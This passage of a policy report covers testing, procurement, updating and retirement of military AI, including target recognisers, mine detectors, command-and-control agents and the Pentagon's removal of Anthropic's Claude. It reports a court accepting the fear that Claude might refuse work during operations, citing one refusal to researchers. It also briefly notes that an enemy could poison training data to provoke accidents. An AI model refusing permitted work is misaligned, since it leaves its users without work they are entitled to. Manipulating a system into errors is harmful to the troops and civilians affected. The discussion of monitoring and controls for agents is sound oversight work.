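In this example, a short test does better than no test or a long one, but the figures leave out false alarms. If the detector controls a weapon and the fault makes it attack friendly vehicles, the extra targets it finds would not make up for the deaths.

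Clark, Crone and Patt argue more broadly in *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report, that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can defeat a better-equipped one. Their example is Ukraine's Black Sea campaign, where small teams kept changing the hulls, payloads and software of their naval drones. They think the US military is slow to adapt because those who fight are too far from those who supply them, intelligence authorities are separate from operations, and budgets follow predicted needs.

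Their list of main barriers does not include testing. They want to send out "validated" changes and to build simulations that stress-test each change before release. Their argument supports faster testing and delivery more than releasing untested software. But a simulation may leave out the new tactic, so a force that relied on simulation would need early results from the field.

Ruzic argues that Western procurement rewards accuracy in controlled tests, which can be a poor guide to combat because a laboratory cannot reproduce everything the enemy will do. He would give more weight to the cost of each successful attack and the time needed to field an improvement. He also describes a Chinese military doctrine, dissipative warfare, that treats the time Western forces spend on human review and certification as an opening to exploit.

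But Ruzic's main example cannot show how much harm hasty updates do, because he relies on Russia's figures for the Lancet and acknowledges that secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about its failures. He accepts that the Russian approach sacrifices reliability and meaningful human review, and that Ukraine's wartime system would not work as a peacetime model. His proposals include ethical checks on rapid prototyping and controlled experiments with allies in combat conditions.

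Those who want evidence before release have a military argument as well as an ethical one. In a letter about the revision of Directive 3000.09, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an accident with a hastily fielded system could cost American forces the right to use an ally's bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to manipulate the system into causing one. This concern is greatest for rushed updates, because the enemy may know which tactic prompted the change and may have influenced the new training data.

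Someone who favors fast updates could reply that laboratory tests would not reliably catch this kind of manipulation either, and that troops need a correction now. The limited release partly meets both concerns, because three drones can start using the update while the others are held back until there is evidence that it works. It does not help if the fault is rare or if a single mistake would be unacceptable.

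### Replacing a language model or correcting a target recogniser

The January strategy's best-known deadline is for general AI models from commercial suppliers. The department's AI office must arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a primary criterion for future purchases. The deadline has little to do with updating a navy's detection system to find a new type of mine, although supporters of both kinds of update often make the same argument about speed.

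| | Replacing a language model | Correcting a target recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reason | The supplier has released a better model | The enemy has changed tactics |
| Cost of waiting | Staff go without an improvement | Troops miss targets or face more false alarms |
| Range of uses to test | Very wide, from office letters to planning | Narrow, with known types of target |
| Main difficulty | Deciding what counts as a right answer | Finding enough confirmed examples |

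The old language model usually works as well after a new release as it did before, so taking a few weeks to test the new one does less harm than a delay in correcting a recogniser. Waiting can do more harm if, for example, the old model has a serious security flaw or the enemy is already using the better one. A new language model can also behave differently in thousands of uses that nobody has listed. Staff may have written instructions to work around the old model's mistakes, and other software may expect answers in a particular format.

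Thirty days can be enough to test a model that summarises public documents, where a reader can check the source, but may be too short for one that recommends targets. The department could meet the deadline for low-risk work and release the model for other tasks as it passes the tests for each. The department would also have to keep its test results current, because suppliers can alter a model on their own servers without changing its name. The White House memorandum tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

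A month may be too long to wait for an urgent correction to a recogniser. The navy could prepare the fixed tests and release rules in peacetime, so that when a new mine appears, it only has to test the recogniser on that mine.

### Testing AI agents in command and control

An AI agent combines a model with memory, tools and software that lets it carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Agent Network, one of seven priority projects in the January strategy, will use agents to search military data continuously and suggest options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing when it launched the project in June 2026. In a paper published in August, Richard and colleagues examined how far existing tests could justify confidence in such systems in command and control, the process by which commanders direct their forces.

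A review of 240 documented testing practices identified eight assumptions behind them, which fall into four groups. Testers assume that they can specify the range of possible behaviour, that the system stays stable, that they can learn about the whole from testing its parts, and that people can supervise it. AI agents weaken all eight assumptions. An agent may choose a data source that testers never considered, or call on another agent that joined after the system's approval.

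Stability matters most for updates. An agent that remembers earlier work can start to behave differently without an update, so its test results can go out of date with nothing to prompt new tests. Mistakes can also build up, because the output of one step becomes the input of the next. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a 50-step task will be free of errors only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

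Richard and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. Testers could support narrower claims if the methods for doing so mature:

- The agent works within a defined mission, such as planning supply routes in one region.
- Its sequence of steps is sound, as well as its final answer.
- Software blocks certain actions while the agent is running, such as sending an order without a commander's approval.
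- Testers have measured how much its results vary when they repeat the same task.

If an agent completes 299 repetitions of one planning task without a dangerous error, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 1% for that task under those conditions. But they will have learned little about how the agent would respond to a false report from the enemy. Richard and colleagues leave human supervision for later research, because testing it requires experiments with people and a stable system for them to supervise.

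Some of the evidence can come only from actual use. Richard and colleagues therefore propose making approval a continuing decision, with gradual fielding, monitoring for changes in behaviour or goals, and periodic new baseline measurements. Where testers cannot produce evidence, the approval should state when it expires and who is responsible for the remaining risk. The paper draws on practice in aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and other fields where officials manage systems that change while in use.

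Approval for a route-planning agent might lapse after 90 days, when the supplier changes the underlying model, or when the agent gains access to a new database. A named officer would then have to renew the approval on fresh evidence, restrict the agent or switch it off. The paper excludes conventional machine learning, so it does not measure how well tests work for a target recogniser. But a navy could still have approval for unsupervised use of its mine detector lapse as soon as divers confirm a mine that was not in the tests.

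## Planning, buying and retiring a system over its whole life

When an approval lapses because the enemy has laid a new kind of mine, the navy needs a corrected model. Whether it can get one depends largely on decisions officials made years earlier, when they planned and bought the system.

### Old vehicles with new software

*Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), explains that the parts of a military system age at very different rates. The hull and mechanical parts of a large vehicle may last for decades and its computers and sensors for several years, but its software changes within days or weeks. The paper calls this mismatch the lifecycle paradox. In its example, a system certified in 2025 will have to run models trained on data from 2040 without being fully certified again.

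If a vehicle serves for 30 years and the force updates its model every six weeks, it will run about 260 versions of the model (30 × 52 ÷ 6). If the force also replaces the onboard computer every six years, those versions will run on five computers. Planners in 2025 cannot know what a model will need in 2040, but they can leave spare space, electrical power and cooling for a larger computer. They can also require a documented interface between the sensor and the recognition software, so that a later supplier can replace either one.

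The usual way of buying weapons makes it difficult to keep military AI current. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a process that moves through fixed stages and assumes that requirements stay the same. The F-35 fighter began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first deliveries came in 2011. A list of enemy vehicles written at the start of such a programme would be badly out of date by the end. A more durable requirement would state how quickly the supplier must be able to add a new vehicle to the list.

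Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification, in which testers recheck only the parts of the safety argument that depend on a changed module. After an update to a drone's target recogniser, for example, they would recheck recognition and anything that uses its results, but not the engine controls. They would still have to rerun all the recognition tests, so the method saves no testing within the changed module. Incremental certification is also unproven in defence. The white paper schedules demonstrations for 2027 to 2029, and fortiss hopes to be a partner in that work.

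### How far the American buying rules cover AI

The Pentagon's main procedure for buying software is the Software Acquisition Pathway, which dates from 2020 and allows frequent small releases. Lugo and Davis, at Purdue University, applied its written rules to a hypothetical programme called Targeting AI. The system would combine camera images, radar and intercepted signals and recommend targets to a human operator. It would run on computers near the front with unreliable communications. For comparison, they took an ordinary flight planner, which calculates fuel-efficient routes from weather, airspace and aircraft data, through the same steps.

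They rated how well the rules address each of five needs. "Explicit" means the rules give a direct instruction, assign a responsibility or set a trigger for action. "Partial" means the guidance is relevant but too general for different offices to apply consistently, and "absent" means there is no useful guidance.

| Need | Support for Targeting AI | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Little, but the advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents that an office may overlook |
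| Data and data rights | Partial | The origin of the data, the quality of labels and the data needed for retraining |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, parameters and software |
| Life-cycle management | Partial | How to detect drift, and what should trigger retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A fixed point at which someone checks that operators can override the system |

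None of the needs got the lowest rating. The rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner in all five areas, which suggests that the gaps come from the use of machine learning rather than from vague rules in general. The planner's weather and aircraft data already have owners and update schedules, and the same inputs always produce the same route.

The gap in traceability would matter most after a bad update. If Targeting AI started missing launchers, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data, altered parameters or an ordinary software bug, because they would have no record of which data and settings produced each version. They also could not be sure which earlier version was safe to restore. The missing triggers create a different risk, which Lugo and Davis call "procedural flattening". A team may treat a retrained model as a routine software update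 and skip the checks it needs.

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI that adds to the support for life-cycle management. Lugo and Davis read it as supporting contract terms for continued testing, independent evaluation, rollback and standards that a new version must meet before release. It also recommends that agencies control their own test data and that the data represent real conditions of use. Lugo and Davis therefore judged its support for monitoring and updates to be explicit, but the memorandum gives no method for detecting distribution shift and no threshold for retraining. It also does not apply to AI used as part of a national security system, which would normally include a targeting programme, so a military office that wants its terms may have to adopt them voluntarily.

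Lugo and Davis propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI. During planning, each programme would have to define its triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed approval. An office might still choose poor thresholds before it has seen the model in use, but it would at least have thresholds to revise.

The study examined written rules, not how offices apply them. A competent office may write good triggers without being told to, while a careless one may ignore explicit instructions. Only one of the two researchers had worked in defence acquisition, so that researcher assigned all the ratings, and nobody checked whether another expert would agree. The study covers only the planning phase, and its rules were collected in November 2025, before the department's January 2026 AI strategy. The GAO's survey of ten real projects found similar uncertainty about monitoring.

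### What a contract has to settle

According to Goussac and Boulanin, the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures. A navy that buys a mine detector and expects to update it needs to agree several terms with the supplier before signing, because it will have much less bargaining power once the software is on its drones.

First, the navy needs rights to the data and the model. To retrain the mine detector, another company would need the sonar images, their labels, the learned parameters, and the training software with its settings. If the original supplier keeps the labels, the navy has to pay for the labelling again. If the supplier keeps the old images, the new company can train only on recent ones, and the model may get worse at detecting older mines. The supplier may refuse to hand over methods that it also sells to others. As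 a compromise, it could deposit a copy with a third party, who would release it if the supplier went bankrupt or stopped supporting the model.

Independent testers need access to every version before release. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states cannot simply accept a supplier's assurances and need either their own experts or trusted outside evaluators. The navy should keep the test images itself so the supplier cannot train on them.

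The contract also needs a performance floor, the lowest score a new version may have. The number of test images matters as much as the floor. Suppose the floor is 85% recall and the test has 100 images, each of a different mine. A version with a true recall of 80% would still pass about 13% of the time, while one with a true recall of 90% would fail about 4% of the time. The parties should agree on the size of the test and on who pays for a second one. They also need a separate floor for each type of mine, since the overall average can hide a drop in recall on one type.

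A right to roll back is useless if the supplier has deleted the earlier version or its licence has expired. The navy should be able to keep the last approved version and the software needed to run it, and to continue using both for an agreed period.

Response times are harder to define. A supplier can promise to deliver a retrained model within ten days of receiving 300 labelled images, but it cannot promise to find a mine that nobody has seen yet. It also cannot control how long the navy takes to collect and declassify the images. A useful contract would therefore set deadlines for both sides.

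Finally, the navy needs money to update the detector after delivery. If each of the 260 updates in the earlier example cost $200,000, together they would cost $52 million, more than five times the price of a $10 million detector. These figures are invented, but a navy that budgets only for the purchase cannot correct its model. Annual funding, as in the Navy's 2026 machine-learning contract with one-year options, partly solves this, but a supplier may be reluctant to keep specialists available for work that might not be renewed.

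The three countries that Goussac and Boulanin studied have dealt with parts of this problem:

- The United States called in its 2022 plan for responsible AI for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies when a system cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles.
- Britain set limits in 2024 of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones, with an early basic version that suppliers then improve. In November 2025 it began a pilot of the AI Model Arena, which tests suppliers' models against the defence ministry's benchmarks.
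- Ukraine lets military units buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products.

The Ukrainian method is fast, but a unit buying a few drones has little power to negotiate over data or rollback. A central office could solve this by imposing standard terms on every seller in the catalogue. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to determine how states apply their responsible AI commitments in these faster processes. Their report does not cover rollback or response times, and much of its evidence comes from policy documents, which may differ from what officials put in contracts.

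Some suppliers offer "AI as a service", in which the customer pays for continuous updates, usually through a cloud platform. This avoids a new negotiation for each update, but testers never have a finished product to accept. The supplier may also control when the model changes, unless the contract lets the customer hold back an update.

### Depending on a supplier

A state that imports a military system may receive a model that it can run but cannot retrain. If the enemy changes tactics, the importer has to send recordings abroad, and these may reveal where its forces operate and what its sensors miss. It then has to wait while the supplier serves other customers. The supplier will probably put threats to its own country first, so a small state whose enemy uses an unusual launcher could wait a long time.

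Export controls can add to the delay. The United States has treaties with Australia and Britain that exempt certain defence goods from the standard controls, but a buyer without such a treaty may need permission before it receives an update. Ukraine relied mainly on imports and donations early in the war and later shifted to domestic production, although mostly with foreign components. A state that cannot shift to domestic production can still keep its own labelled recordings. It can use them to test each update against local threats and to show the supplier what the model gets wrong.

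Even the largest buyer can lose access to a pretrained model if the supplier withdraws it or the government excludes the supplier. A model that runs on the supplier's servers can stop at once, but if the force holds the parameters, its existing copies can keep working while it looks for a replacement. In either case, developers have to adapt the replacement, adjust the software around it and repeat the tests.

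The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, shows how long retiring a system can take. The US military had used Claude since 2024, including for classified work. Anthropic's terms restricted its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline to stop using its products.

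*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said about 90% of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that the work on Maven had moved months before. In MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, however, several people familiar with the matter said that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude had been embedded in Maven.

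The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped, 220 days after the designation. By comparison, its strategy aims to make new models available within 30 days of release. The department was also fighting a war and defending itself in court during those 220 days, so they don't measure technical difficulty alone. But Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such models are "not just plug and play".

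Courts have disagreed about the exclusion. A federal judge in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a different law. In the majority's view, this law does not require the supplier to have a bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

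The majority accepted that the department's fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation was reasonable. The evidence included a refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. But the California judge found that the department's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

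Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but he gave no test results and was defending the department's decision. Having a second model already approved would make a forced replacement faster. However, both models would need testing after every update, and the second would help little if both were built on the same pretrained model.

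Buyers can prepare more cheaply by keeping a list of every system that contains a given model, including other contractors' products. They can also negotiate a notice period for the model's withdrawal and settle any limits on its use before other companies build it into their software.

### International and national frameworks

International documents on military AI give little guidance on such details. The clearest binding duty is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons while developing or buying them, but sets no method for the review.

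UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The resolution does not bind states, although much of the law it refers to does. It contains no procedure for testing an update or retiring a model. The resolution led to plans for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states use such meetings to compare how they buy military AI.

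The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* is more practical and makes recommendations on standards, testing and human oversight. It is advice to governments and industry and creates no legal duties. India's framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), launched in October 2024, comes closest of the three to a working procedure. It gives developers and evaluators criteria under five headings: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework is only guidance, so its effect depends on whether officials make it a condition of a project.

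National rules such as Directive 3000.09 and Britain's JSP 936 bind the officials they cover. A state can also give legal force to a voluntary principle by writing it into a contract. Goussac and Boulanin compared nine national and international sets of principles from 2019 to 2025 and found that they consistently call for testing throughout a system's life. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish what this means for suppliers, including acceptable error rates, required documents and test methods. A contract for a mine detector could define "reliable" as "at least 80% recall for each known type of mine, measured every three months on images the supplier has not seen". Officials need technical knowledge to write such a clause, and commercial secrecy may limit what they can check.

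### Retiring a model

Some faults are beyond repair by retraining, such as a camera model's inability to tell drone crews' vans from civilian ones. A force has good reason to plan a model's withdrawal if:

- several updates have failed to bring it back above its performance floor on current targets
- corrections regularly arrive after the enemy has changed tactics again
- the onboard computer cannot run any version that passes the tests
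- nobody can produce new assurance evidence, for example because the training data are lost

None of these settles the date of withdrawal, which also depends on how good the alternative is and whether people check the model's alarms.

A force has to start buying the replacement before the old model becomes unacceptable. Suppose that a detector's recall just after each update has been falling by four percentage points a year and now stands at 87%, with a floor of 75%:

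Time left = (87 − 75) ÷ 4 = 3 years

If a replacement takes three years, the British limit for a digital programme, the force has to begin work on it now. The enemy's tactics may not change at a steady rate, so beginning earlier would be safer.

To withdraw the model, the force has to find every copy, including any on drones, spare computers, laboratory servers, contractors' machines and allies' systems. It should delete the working copies and change the drones' software to reject the old version, even though it carries a valid signature. Otherwise, a crew restoring a drone from an old backup could put the model back into service by accident. Developers also need to trace any other models they built from the retired one, because these may have inherited the fault that caused its withdrawal.

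The force should keep one secure copy of the retired system, along with its test results and records of where and when units used it, because investigators may need to rerun it after an accident. The labelled images are also worth keeping, because an enemy can return to an old tactic and a successor system will need examples of it. The purchase contract should already state whether the supplier may keep its own copy or continue using the navy's recordings to train models for other customers.

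A retired model can still help an enemy who obtains it, because a successor trained on the same images or built from the same pretrained model may fail in some of the same ways. The force therefore has reason to keep the retired model secret for as long as any related model remains in service.
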